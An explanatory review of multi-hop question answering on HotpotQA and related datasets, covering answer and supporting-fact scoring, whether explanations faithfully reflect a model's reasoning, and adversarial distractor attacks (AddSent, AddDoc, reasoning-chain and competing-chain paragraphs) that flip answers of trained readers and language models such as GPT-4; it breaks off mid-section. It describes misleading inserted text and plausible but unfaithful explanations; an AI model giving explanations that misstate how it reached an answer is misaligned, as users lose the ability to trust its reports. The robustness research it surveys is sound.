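# Multi-hop question answering: why small text changes break it, and whether explanations show the reasoning used

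## What is a multi-hop question, and what counts as explaining an answer?

Multi-hop question answering is a task in natural language processing in which a computer has to combine several facts, often from different documents, to answer one question. A typical example is "What island is located 808 nmi northwest of the capital of Hawaii?" (nmi stands for nautical miles). Wikipedia's article on Honolulu identifies the city as the capital of Hawaii, and its article on Laysan places that island 808 nautical miles northwest of Honolulu. Combining the two facts gives the answer, Laysan.

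Each of these steps is a hop, which finds one fact that the next step or the answer needs. Honolulu is the bridge entity, which the first hop finds and the second hop starts from. The question never names it. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this question in *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering* to show that one misleading sentence can change a model's answer from Laysan to Guangzhou.

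Researchers count hops in different ways. In *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) point out that a hop goes from one document to another in some work, and from one section of a long document to the next in other work. They define a question as multi-hop if its answer follows from some group of at least two texts in a given set. A reasoning chain is an ordering of that group in which each text leads to the next. This definition describes how the question relates to the texts but doesn't specify what a model does with them. A model could answer "Laysan" without working out what the capital of Hawaii is.

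### HotpotQA and two later datasets

The island question comes from HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 112,779 questions written by paid crowd workers. Each worker saw two Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote a question meant to require both, and marked the sentences that determine the answer. The two paragraphs are called the gold paragraphs, and the marked sentences are called the supporting facts. For the island question, the gold paragraphs are the openings of the articles on Laysan and Honolulu, and each contains one supporting fact.

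Yang and colleagues followed hyperlinks to find pairs of paragraphs worth asking about. If the first paragraph of one article links to another article, the subject of that second article can usually serve as a bridge entity. Questions from such pairs, called bridge questions, make up about 80% of the dataset, according to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023). The rest are comparison questions, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" These name both entities, so there is no hidden one to find.

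The label "bridge" covers more than chains like the one to Laysan. When Yang and colleagues sorted 100 test and development questions by hand, 42 required the reader to identify a bridge entity and then look something up about it. Another 15 asked for an entity that meets several conditions, such as the former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates nicknamed "The Cobra". A reader can check those conditions in any order. Yang and colleagues judged that six of the 100 questions needed only one of the two paragraphs.

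Most of the experiments on misleading text use HotpotQA's distractor setting. For each question, a search program picks eight Wikipedia paragraphs, called distractors, that share words and word pairs with the question. They are not needed to answer it and may point to a wrong answer. The program shuffles them with the two gold paragraphs and gives the model all ten. The workers who wrote the questions had not seen the distractors, so nobody checked whether these paragraphs offered a tempting wrong answer. In the harder "full wiki" setting, the model must find its own paragraphs among more than five million, and it may fail only because the search missed a document. The distractor setting always includes the evidence, which makes it easier to study how the model reads.

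Two later datasets give more detail about the intended reasoning steps. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, combined single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, using filters meant to block shortcuts. They also kept the sub-questions and intermediate answers. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA from templates and attached a reasoning path of linked facts from the database Wikidata to each one. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering*, treat all three datasets as the standard benchmarks, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) still tests its model on MuSiQue.

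### Scoring an answer

HotpotQA takes its two answer scores from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier dataset of questions about single passages. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the model's answer is the same string as the gold answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the model's words that also occur in the gold answer, recall is the share of the gold answer's words that the model produced, and

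F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Before comparing, HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, puts everything in lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Another HotpotQA question asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted to be in 1992 by the IFFHS, a football statistics body. The gold answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper". Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, added a misleading document, and the model they tested answered "IFFHS World's Best Defender" instead. Two of the four words in that prediction, "World's" and "Best", occur in the gold answer, so precision is 2/4. The gold answer has three words, so recall is 2/3. The wrong answer therefore gets an F1 of 4/7, or about 0.57. The same arithmetic gives the following for the island question.

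| Gold answer | Model's answer | Correct? | Precision | Recall | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's Best Goalkeeper | IFFHS World's Best Defender | no | 2/4 | 2/3 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Laysan | Guangzhou | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laysan | the island of Laysan | yes | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The wordy but correct answer in the last row has a lower F1 than the wrong answer in the first. This affects experiments with misleading text, where experimenters often make a fake answer by changing one word of the real one. A model that gives the fake answer still gets partial credit, so the drop in average F1 understates how many answers became wrong. EM gives no partial credit, but it also marks correct answers wrong for harmless differences in phrasing.

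Supporting facts are scored the same way, but by sentence instead of by word. A model that gives only the Laysan sentence has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. Joint EM is 1 only if both the answer and the full set of sentences are right. Joint F1 is calculated from the product of the two precisions and the product of the two recalls. The first model that Yang and colleagues tested on the development questions had an answer F1 of 58.3 out of 100 and a supporting-fact F1 of 66.7, but a joint EM of only 11.6. Crowd workers matched each other exactly on both the answer and the sentences in about 52% of cases. Most of their disagreement was over the sentences, so the standard for a good explanation is less definite than the standard for a good answer.

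Many evaluations skip the sentences. *Omanic* (2026) argues that benchmarks such as MuSiQue usually lead researchers to score only the final answer, which makes it hard to tell a model that combined the facts from one that found a shortcut. A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer while skipping at least one intended hop.

### How a trained reader and a language model answer

Until large language models took over, the usual system was a trained reader: a model that learns from a question answering dataset to pick the answer out of supplied text. The language-processing network BERT shows the method in its simplest form. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, feed the question and the passage into the network as one sequence. For each word i the network computes a vector T_i, a list of numbers that represents the word in its surroundings. Training also produces a start vector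 S and an end vector E. The probability that word i begins the answer is

P(i) = exp(S · T_i) / Σ_j exp(S · T_j),

where the sum runs over all the words of the passage. A matching formula with E gives the probability that a word ends the answer, and the model returns the stretch of text with the best combined score. For the island question, "Laysan" should score highest as both the first and the last word. HotpotQA's first model also had a small component that chose between "yes", "no" and a stretch of text, since some comparison questions need a yes or a no.

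With this design, every answer except yes or no must be text from the context, so the model can answer "Guangzhou" only once someone has put Guangzhou into a paragraph. The formula also doesn't include the intermediate step, Honolulu. Training rewards the model for predicting the right first and last word of the answer, whether or not it has connected Honolulu with the capital of Hawaii.

A large language model writes its answer instead of copying it from the supplied text. As *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the prompt, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The prompt may contain the question and ten paragraphs, or the question alone. A model can often answer without any paragraphs because it learned facts while being trained to predict the next word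 across an enormous body of text. These facts are called its parametric knowledge. They complicate the experiments, since a model that saw the Laysan article in training may answer "Laysan" without using the supplied paragraphs.

The other difference is that a language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each new token depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far, so a sentence such as "The capital of Hawaii is Honolulu" becomes input for the words that follow. Many current systems also add a search tool. Ji and colleagues distinguish systems that search once and then read from systems that alternate between reasoning and searching. An alternating system might look up the capital of Hawaii, then search for islands northwest of Honolulu.

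### What counts as an explanation

Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2020), in *A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension*, treat an explanation as an account of how the model got from the problem to its conclusion. Mavi and colleagues instead describe an explainable system as one that outputs the correct reasoning chain along with the answer. The two definitions agree when the model followed that chain, but a system that took a shortcut can satisfy the second and fail the first.

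Researchers have offered five things as explanations of multi-hop answers:

- Attention maps. An attention weight is the share that one position's representation receives when a network layer combines information from many positions, and a map displays these weights over the words. Jiang and Bansal built a reader whose weights over the question should settle on "father of Kasper Schmeichel" at the first hop and on "voted by IFFHS in 1992" at the second.
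- Supporting facts. The model names the sentences it offers as evidence, here one about Honolulu and one about Laysan.
- Sub-questions. The system splits the question into "What is the capital of Hawaii?" and "What island is located 808 nmi northwest of Honolulu?", and answers each in turn.
- Graph paths. The system links entities from the text in a network and presents a route through it, from Hawaii by way of Honolulu to Laysan. The 2019 reader DFGN works with such a graph, and Ding and colleagues cite its makers' claim that it reasons step by step along the graph as a person would.
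- Written reasoning. A language model produces a chain of thought, reasoning that it writes out before its answer, sometimes with a record of its searches.

All five can look right even when the model reached its answer another way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore urge researchers to distinguish two terms from earlier work. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model produced its answer.

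Suppose a trained model answers "Laysan" only because the question asks for an island and the Laysan paragraph contains the words "808 nmi northwest". It has not used the Honolulu sentence. Another part of the same network, trained on crowd workers' labels to predict which sentences people consider relevant, lists both sentences as supporting facts. Anyone who checks the result will find a correct answer, two relevant sentences and a complete chain from Hawaii to Laysan. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the model used only one of the two sentences to answer. This could happen in HotpotQA's first model because it produced the sentence labels and the answer from separate outputs on top of shared layers, and it did not have to use the labels to choose the answer.

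Human approval is therefore the wrong test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They also rule out comparison with gold labels, which record what a person thinks the model should have used. By that argument, the supporting-fact scores above measure agreement with crowd workers, and a high score does not establish faithfulness. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a display that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would learn when to trust the model, although the highlights would have nothing to do with its decisions.

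The remaining way to test an explanation is to change the input and see how the model responds. One method deletes the words or sentences that the explanation ranks as most important. If the answer stays the same, they were probably less important than the ranking implied. For the island question, an experimenter could delete the Honolulu sentence and check whether the model still returns "Laysan". A second method makes small changes that should not matter and compares the explanations before and after. It assumes that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs uses similar reasoning, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption.

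Researchers study why a model that answers correctly can fail after a perturbation, a change to the question or context that leaves the correct answer unchanged. They also study how far an explanation shows the steps that produced the answer. A perturbation can test both at once, so Ding and colleagues scored answers and supporting facts on the same altered paragraphs. If a model really went from Hawaii to Honolulu and then looked for an island 808 nautical miles to the northwest, a sentence about a different place in a different direction should not change its answer. If the answer does change, that counts against the explanation as well as the model.

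If adding a sentence to the text changes the model's answer, that is not conclusive evidence that the model skipped a hop, because it may have followed both hops on the original text and failed only with the new sentence. An unchanged answer is also weak evidence that it followed both, since the added sentence may not have affected whatever shortcut the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some input, and would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input than collect single counterexamples.

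## How can one added sentence or paragraph change a correct answer?

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced AddSent, an early attack on trained models that turns a question into a statement about something else and puts it at the end of the passage. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", AddSent swaps ABC for NBC and "domestic" for "foreign", then inserts the stock answer "Central Park" to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers correct the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the right answer. AddSent tries up to five such sentences on each model and counts the worst result. On SQuAD, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People lost only 3.4 points when shown one randomly chosen sentence per question.

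A SQuAD question needs only one passage, so AddSent can't show whether a model skips a hop. Two later attacks on HotpotQA were designed to test this.

### AddDoc: a false copy of the answer paragraph

Jiang and Bansal read 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA and found a shortcut in 26 of them. One example is the question of what the IFFHS voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. Only one of the ten paragraphs mentions such a vote, so a model can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper," by searching for words like "IFFHS" and "1992", without working out who the father is. Their attack, AddDoc, adds a paragraph that fits the same words but has a different answer.

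They illustrate the procedure with a question about the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer. One gold paragraph gives his employer as Tata Consultancy Services, and the other places that company in Mumbai. AddDoc then takes four steps:

1. Copy the answer paragraph, which here is the one about Tata Consultancy Services.
2. Swap in a fake answer. "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi", a close neighbour in GloVe, a table of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie near each other. If no neighbour is suitable, AddDoc draws a random answer from the dataset. In a longer answer it changes a single word, which is how "Goalkeeper" became "Defender".
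3. Replace the bridge entity. Otherwise the copy would place Tata Consultancy Services in Delhi and contradict the real paragraph. AddDoc substitutes the title of a random article, "Valencia Street Circuit", and also replaces any mention of the other gold paragraph's title.
4. Balance the titles. A random title that occurs nowhere else in the context could give the false paragraph away, so AddDoc also brings in a genuine paragraph that contains it.

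Each new paragraph replaces an old distractor, so the number of paragraphs stays the same. The context now describes Valencia Street Circuit Limited, an Indian technology company with headquarters in Delhi. Mumbai is still the only correct answer, because Warrier never worked for Valencia Street Circuit. Jiang and Bansal read 50 altered examples and found none in which the fake answer contradicted the real one.

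The main test was harsher than adding one paragraph because it used four false paragraphs for every gold paragraph that contained the answer. The score of the one-hop reader, HotpotQA's first model, fell from 42.32 to 26.67 EM. The score of the two-hop reader, which is meant to shift its attention over the question from one hop to the next, fell from 47.68 to 34.71. These averages understate the damage to bridge questions because Jiang and Bansal left the comparison questions, about a fifth of the total, unchanged. If the one-hop reader's score on the comparison questions stayed the same, it lost roughly 20 points on the bridge questions.

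When the attack changed the one-hop reader's answer from correct to incorrect, the new answer overlapped at least one false paragraph 96.3% of the time. Some answers began in one paragraph and ended several paragraphs later. These readers score the first and last words of an answer separately, so one false paragraph can supply the beginning and another the end.

AddDoc is better evidence of a skipped hop than AddSent. The false paragraph matches the wording of the last hop but has no connection to Warrier or his employer, so a model that had identified the employer would have a reason to reject it. The two-hop reader's better score offers only limited support for this, because most of its lead over the one-hop reader was there before the attack. It led by 5.4 points on the original text and 8.0 on the altered text.

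Jiang and Bansal also trained both readers to predict the supporting facts. This raised the one-hop reader's score under attack from 26.67 to 34.00, and they inferred that the extra training had pushed it to find the evidence for the first hop. The same training lowered the two-hop reader's score under attack from 34.71 to 32.30. They suggest that the two-hop reader trained without this task had focused on predicting answers, which would make its higher score a poor guide to how well it follows hops.

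Results on later trained readers complicate things further. Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, collected F1 scores on Jiang and Bansal's altered questions:

| Reader | Original F1 | F1 with AddDoc | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, a graph-based reader | 80.2 | 61.1 | 19.1 |
| HGN, another graph-based reader | 82.2 | about 78.9 | about 3.3 |
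| RoBERTa reader trained on all of HotpotQA | 77.0 | 65.2 | 11.8 |
| RoBERTa readers trained on single-hop questions | 66.7 | 63.7 | 3.0 |

RoBERTa is a pretrained network similar to BERT. The readers in the last two rows process the question with one paragraph at a time and compare candidate answers only at the end. They cannot use "Tata Consultancy Services" from one paragraph to interpret another, but they kept most of their scores. F1 gives partial credit for fake answers, and the comparison questions had not changed. Some bridge questions also need only one paragraph. Jiang and Bansal give the example "Who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut?" The paragraph on *The Babadook* names the director, says the film was her debut and names the producers, so adding a false paragraph cannot make a second hop necessary.

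A small loss under AddDoc is therefore poor evidence that a model connects paragraphs. The readers in the last row, which cannot connect them, lost slightly less than HGN.

### The reasoning-chain attack: a small change to one hop

Ding and colleagues criticized AddDoc for needing a dataset that marks the gold paragraphs and for assuming that the bridge entity is the title of one of them. They also suspected that replacing names makes false text less distracting, because the text no longer concerns anything in the question. Their 2021 attack keeps the names and changes the relation between them.

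For the question about the island northwest of Hawaii's capital, the program first finds the reasoning chain. A classifier discards paragraphs that look irrelevant. Language-processing tools then extract named entities and statements that relate one thing to another from the remaining paragraphs, and the program joins these into a graph. The chain is the shortest path from an entity in the question to the answer. Here it runs from Hawaii to Honolulu by the relation "capital", and from Honolulu to Laysan by "located 808 nmi northwest".

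Next, a model based on BERT marks the part of the question that belongs to the first hop, and the rest becomes the second. The program chooses one hop and replaces its common nouns, adjectives and verbs with antonyms, or with their nearest neighbours in GloVe if no antonym is available. It doesn't change names or numbers. In the second hop of the island question, "located" became "adjacent", "nmi" became "l/s" and "northwest" became "southwest". The program then picks a fake answer, Guangzhou, and uses rules adapted from AddSent to combine it with the altered question into a statement. In the finished sentence, the island of Guangzhou "is adjacent 808 l/s southwest of the capital of Hawaii". The program inserts a copy at a random position in every paragraph.

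The program similarly handles questions that ask for something meeting several conditions. For a question whose answer is Nicholas Farrar Hughes, it wrote a sentence describing Otto Emil Plath as a fisheries biologist and Aurelia Plath's nephew. The sentence keeps one of the question's conditions but changes the other, so Otto Emil Plath is not a valid answer.

Ding and colleagues tried the attack on three readers, using all 7,405 of HotpotQA's development questions:

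| Reader | Original EM | EM under attack | Points lost | Share of original score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA's first model | 42.5 | 29.9 | 12.6 | 30% |
| DFGN | 55.9 | 25.6 | 30.3 | 54% |
| SAE | 67.7 | 43.0 | 24.7 | 36% |

The supporting-fact scores fell even further. DFGN scored 13 points higher than HotpotQA's first model before the attack and 4 points lower after it. Ding and colleagues took the larger losses of DFGN and SAE as a challenge to reader models that use graphs, since a false sentence adds false nodes and links to the graph.

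That is a plausible account of DFGN. Xiao, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamically Fused Graph Network for Multi-hop Reasoning*, describe how it links named entities that occur in the same sentence, entities with the same name anywhere in the selected text, and the title entity of a paragraph with the other entities there. At each step the network gives entity i a value between 0 and 1,

m_i = σ(q · V e_i / √d),

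where q is a vector for the question, e_i a vector for the entity, V a learned matrix and d the length of the question vector. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Entities with high values pass more information to their neighbours. The network then updates the question vector, repeats the process, and feeds what it has gathered back into the words of the text, from which it selects an answer.

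The vector e_i comes from BERT, so it reflects the words around the name. "Guangzhou" could easily get a high value in a sentence full of words from the question. The sentence also links Guangzhou directly to Hawaii. It appears in every paragraph, so the matching names link its copies to each other.

SAE doesn't fit this account as well. As described in *Select, Answer and Explain* (Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2019), it keeps the two paragraphs it ranks highest, and a pretrained network reads them and directly predicts where the answer starts and ends. SAE's graph links sentences and is used only to predict the supporting facts and decide whether the answer should be "yes", "no" or a stretch of text. False links in the graph therefore can't directly make SAE choose "Guangzhou" over "Laysan". The three readers also use different language networks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect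 of having a graph.

### Which questions and which hops?

The attack lowered DFGN's scores most on questions with a true reasoning chain. Ding and colleagues split HotpotQA's bridge questions into "bridging" questions, which have such a chain, and "intersection" questions, which instead ask for an answer that meets several conditions. They also separated comparison questions with yes-or-no answers from other comparison questions.

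| Question type | Share of questions | Original EM | EM under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | 49.6% | 54.8 | 16.4 |
| Intersection | 32.0% | 52.2 | 26.5 |
| Comparison, other answers | 12.9% | 58.0 | 37.9 |
| Comparison, yes or no | 5.5% | 82.6 | 74.4 |

The researchers concluded that a false chain can mislead a model partway through a sequence of hops. But the attack differs by question type. For a yes-or-no question, the program writes an affirmative sentence if the right answer is yes and a negative one if it is no. A model that trusted the sentence could still give the right answer, so DFGN's score of 74.4 there is weak evidence of its ability to compare.

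A more direct test varied which hop of the bridging question the added sentence altered. DFGN scored 16.4 EM when the sentence altered the first hop, 17.1 when it altered the second and 28.5 when it altered both. Sentences that altered only one hop kept the other word for word, and they lowered the score far more than sentences that altered both. This is good evidence that a closer match to the question makes a sentence more misleading.

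Ding and colleagues also suggested that DFGN matches words at the second hop, because altering the first hop leaves the second hop's wording intact and misled the model slightly more. The gap between 16.4 and 17.1 is too small to support that. It is about 26 questions out of some 3,670, and a single score near 17% on a set that size has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The model that divides questions into hops had an F1 of only 72%, so some "first-hop" sentences must also have altered the wrong words.

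DFGN still lost 26.3 points when the added sentence altered both hops, about two-thirds of the 38.4 it lost with the first-hop version. Much of the drop therefore doesn't depend on leaving one hop of the question unchanged.

### Problems with comparing the attacks

Ding and colleagues report that their reasoning-chain attack lowers DFGN's score more than both earlier attacks. On bridging and intersection questions together, DFGN scored 38.9 EM with AddDoc, 20.1 with AddSent and 19.2 with the reasoning-chain attack. The difference from AddSent is less than one point, and repetition rather than the reasoning chain could explain it. AddSent puts one sentence at the end of the whole context, whereas the reasoning-chain attack repeats its sentence in every paragraph, usually ten times in HotpotQA's distractor setting.

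The starting score in that comparison, 65.3 EM for DFGN before any attack, is also suspect. In the table of question types, DFGN scored 54.8 on bridging questions and 52.2 on intersection questions, an average of 53.8 when weighted by the number of questions. That is close to the overall score of 55.9 and to the 55.66 that Tu and colleagues list for DFGN on the same development set. The 65.3 and the three scores printed beside it are much closer to SAE's results, so someone may have copied the wrong row. If DFGN started at 53.8, AddDoc lowers its score by about 15 points instead of 26. The order of the attacks stays the same if the scores under attack are DFGN's, but the size of each effect is uncertain.

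There is also little support for the idea that changing relations works better than changing names. When Ding and colleagues changed relations, DFGN scored 25.6 and HotpotQA's first model scored 29.9. When they changed names instead, the scores were 26.2 and 30.9. Differences of 0.6 and 1.0 points are weak evidence for a claim about how these models use entities.

Some of Ding and colleagues' added text is also ungrammatical ("Adjacent 808 l/s southwest") or false (Guangzhou is not an island). Jia and Liang paid people to repair their sentences and checked that others could still answer the questions. Ding and colleagues report no comparable check, so nobody knows how many of their sentences are unreadable or accidentally change the right answer. Other researchers can't easily find out, because the attack's code and data were not public, as Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) note in *Seemingly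 Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*.

The main result still stands despite these problems. SAE lost 24.7 points and DFGN lost 30.3, far more than the differences at issue in the doubtful comparisons. The added sentences clearly disrupt these models, but the reason is harder to establish.

### What does a lower score prove?

The usual explanation is that the models match words instead of reasoning. There is good evidence for this, though it comes from single-hop questions. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) examined 100 AddSent examples with a method that estimates how much each word in a question contributes to a model's answer. One question asked whose place a coach took after a particular Super Bowl. The word "Super" contributed little, and adding a sentence about a "Champ Bowl" made the model answer incorrectly. Added sentences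 tended not to mislead the model when they left out a word that contributed a lot. Putting such words back made several of these sentences mislead it, although in some cases the researchers also moved the sentence to the front of the passage, which may have helped.

In a related finding, Jia and Liang's reader models were more likely to stay correct under attack when the question shared an exact phrase with the original passage. For one model, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly shared four consecutive words with the passage, against 21.0% of those it no longer did. A strong match with the true sentence seems to keep the model from choosing a false sentence that matches less well.

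A model that relies on matching words may still follow both hops, however. It could work out that Honolulu is the capital of Hawaii, look for an island 808 nautical miles away, and then get the second hop wrong by ignoring the difference between northwest and southwest. Jia and Liang tested models on questions that needed only one hop, and the average score still fell by half.

Strange text may also confuse a model. Jia and Liang's AddCommon attack searches for a string of ten common English words that makes a given model fail. It doesn't try to include words from the question, and it produces gibberish that contains no false answer. The average F1 of four models still fell from about 76 to 46.1. The search may query a model thousands of times for one question, so it finds weaknesses that ordinary text would rarely expose. Even so, it shows that a score can fall for reasons other than a shortcut.

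The reasoning-chain results also hint that an added sentence can cause errors without leading the model to the fake answer. Moving the sentence from the end of each paragraph to the beginning lowered DFGN's score from 27.9 to 18.8 EM, although the wording and the fake answer stayed the same. The same move made almost no difference to SAE. Ding and colleagues also found that only 51.1% of wrong answers under attack were the fake answer. That figure isn't comparable with the 96.3% for AddDoc, because it seems to include questions that the models already got wrong on the original text, but it leaves room for errors of this kind.

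An experimenter could separate these explanations by inserting ten copies of a harmless sentence, of the same length and equally clumsy, as a control and subtracting whatever damage it does. Ding and colleagues report no such test. Their sentence with both hops altered comes closest, but it still resembles the question and offers a fake answer.

Even when a model fails because of word matching, the cause may lie more in its training data than in the model itself. To test this, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose continuing the model's training on a small number of attacked examples. If it recovers quickly, the original data probably lacked such examples; if it doesn't, the weakness may lie in the model's design. After training on 400 AddSent examples, the reading model BiDAF regained over 60% of the performance it had lost, but it did worse on ordinary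 questions and had probably learned that the false sentence always comes last.

The same doubt applies to HotpotQA. About half of the bridge questions that Jiang and Bansal sampled had a shortcut, so training on that dataset did little to teach a model to check the first hop. The model's failure under attack is evidence about what the training rewarded, and retraining on attacked examples recovers part of the lost performance.

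Jia and Liang also tested only models that predate modern pretraining. Bowman (2021) complains in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers kept citing the findings as facts about current systems. The best model in the study had an F1 of 39 under AddSent. BERT reached 64 a year later, and XLNet, another pretrained network, reached 69 in 2019. XLNet's score was still 20 points lower than without the added text, so the weakness had shrunk but not disappeared. Large language models are mostly unaffected by misleading wording of this kind, as Bhuiya and colleagues found, and misleading them takes a more carefully constructed falsehood.

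## Which changes to the text still mislead large language models?

AddDoc, the attack that lowered the one-hop reader's score by more than a third in 2019, did not lower Llama-2's score. Bhuiya and colleagues tested three open language models on the first 2,000 of the questions that Jiang and Bansal had altered. F1 rose slightly for Llama-2-13B, from 50.3 to 51.7, and for Llama-2-70B, from 53.9 to 54.6. Mixtral-8x7B stayed at 58.0.

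These scores don't prove that the models follow both hops. Nothing connects AddDoc's invented company, Valencia Street Circuit Limited, to Sachin Warrier, so a model can ignore the paragraph about it without working out who employed him. Llama-2-13B also reached an F1 of 44.2 on questions that were missing a needed paragraph, so it was probably taking shortcuts that AddDoc doesn't block. Bhuiya and colleagues concluded that language models needed a different test, in which the false text fits together as well as the true text does.

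### Competing chains

A 2024 attack adds a competing chain of false facts that leads to a different answer but fails one condition of the question. For example, one HotpotQA question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. One supporting paragraph identifies the game as Spy Hunter, and the other names Adam Dawes as the creator of a remake called Highway Pursuit. GPT-4 answered correctly. The attack then added a paragraph about Road Blaster, a vehicular combat game that Atari Corporation supposedly developed in 1983, and another crediting Jonathan Fields with its 2003 remake. GPT-4 changed its answer to Jonathan Fields, although the question specified a game developed by Bally Midway.

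Bhuiya and colleagues illustrate the four-step procedure with a question about the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs ice hockey team played its home games.

1. Split the question in two. The first sub-question asks for the arena and the second asks for its capacity. Bhuiya and colleagues took these sub-questions from an earlier dataset that people had checked.
2. Choose a detail to change. Grammar rules identify what the sub-question asks for ("arena"), leave it alone, and pick a word that modifies something else ("home").
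3. Replace the detail. GPT-4 invents a substitute for a name. For other words, RoBERTa fills in the blank, and filters keep only words that differ in meaning but still sound natural. Here "home" becomes "playoff".
4. Write the false paragraphs. GPT-4 invents an answer to the altered sub-question and carries it into the second one. The result is a paragraph about playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena and another giving that arena 4,500 seats.

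As in AddDoc, the new paragraphs replace ordinary distractors and the question doesn't change. The arena example shows that this method can easily produce an unclear case. A playoff game can be a home game, so the false paragraph doesn't strictly rule out the Maple Leaf Arena. A reader has to rely on the gold paragraph, which says outright that the team played its home games at the Androscoggin Bank Colisée.

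Bhuiya and colleagues checked for such problems more carefully than Ding and colleagues. They read 100 of the 547 items with altered names and found no contradictions. They also read all 132 items with other altered words and discarded 13. Five people then answered 49 questions, choosing from four or five options after reading the relevant true and false sentences. The average participant got 70.6% right. Pooling the five participants' answers raised this to 84.6%, and at least one person was right on 95.9% of the questions.

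The study can't establish whether the false paragraphs affect people, because nobody answered the same questions without the false sentences. Bhuiya and colleagues nevertheless take the result as strong evidence that they don't. Some participants called the task "a bit tricky", and 70.6% is not a high score for a multiple-choice test that has already picked out the relevant sentences. The scoring also lowered that figure by counting an answer as wrong whenever the participant reported a contradiction. The study is better evidence that the questions still have a correct answer. Two of the five participants reported a contradiction in each of five questions, and Bhuiya and colleagues found a real contradiction in only one of those questions.

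GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 under this attack. GPT-4, tested on 250 questions, fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two added paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four, although GPT-4 had written the paragraphs itself. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, on 300 of the questions, each with two linked false paragraphs. The models answered 86.7% to 88.3% of these correctly, compared with 80.7% to 82.3% on a sample of ordinary HotpotQA questions. The samples differ, so this comparison can't measure the effect of the false paragraphs, but it shows no sign of a drop like GPT-3.5's.

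The older results can still help us examine why the false text was misleading. Bhuiya and colleagues compared linked paragraphs, which form one competing chain, with unlinked paragraphs taken from different chains. In an unlinked pair, one paragraph might describe Road Blaster and the other the remake of a different game.

| Model | Original F1 | F1 under attack | Points lost, linked paragraphs | Points lost, unlinked paragraphs |
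|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15 | 7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24 | 25 |
| Longformer, a trained reader | 82.1 | 62.2 | 18 | 23 |

Linked paragraphs reduced the performance of the three open language models more than unlinked ones did, which fits the idea that a complete false path is especially misleading. But unlinked paragraphs caused a drop nearly as large in Mixtral and Llama-2-70B, and a slightly larger one in GPT-3.5. The linked and unlinked groups also contain different questions, so gaps of three or four points are weak evidence that linking matters. Much of the attack's effect seems to come from fluent paragraphs that nearly match the question, whether or not they are linked.

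The trained reader, Longformer, differed more clearly from the language models in a second comparison. In one version of the test, every false paragraph answered an altered form of the second sub-question, much as in AddDoc. Longformer lost about 24 points on this version and 20 on the rest of the test, as one would expect from a reader that matches words at the last hop. The language models did worse on the rest of the test, where some of the false text also concerned the first hop. GPT-3.5, for example, lost 24 points there and 16 on this version.

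The language models made these errors even though the prompt told them to write out their reasoning, splitting the question and answering each part before giving a final answer. When Bhuiya and colleagues sampled several chains of thought and kept the most common answer, Llama-2-13B's score fell by 16.2 points instead of 19.4.

### Text that contradicts what the model remembers

A model that has memorized who made Highway Pursuit can reject Jonathan Fields without comparing the paragraphs. To prevent this, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, took questions from MuSiQue and tried rewriting the facts.

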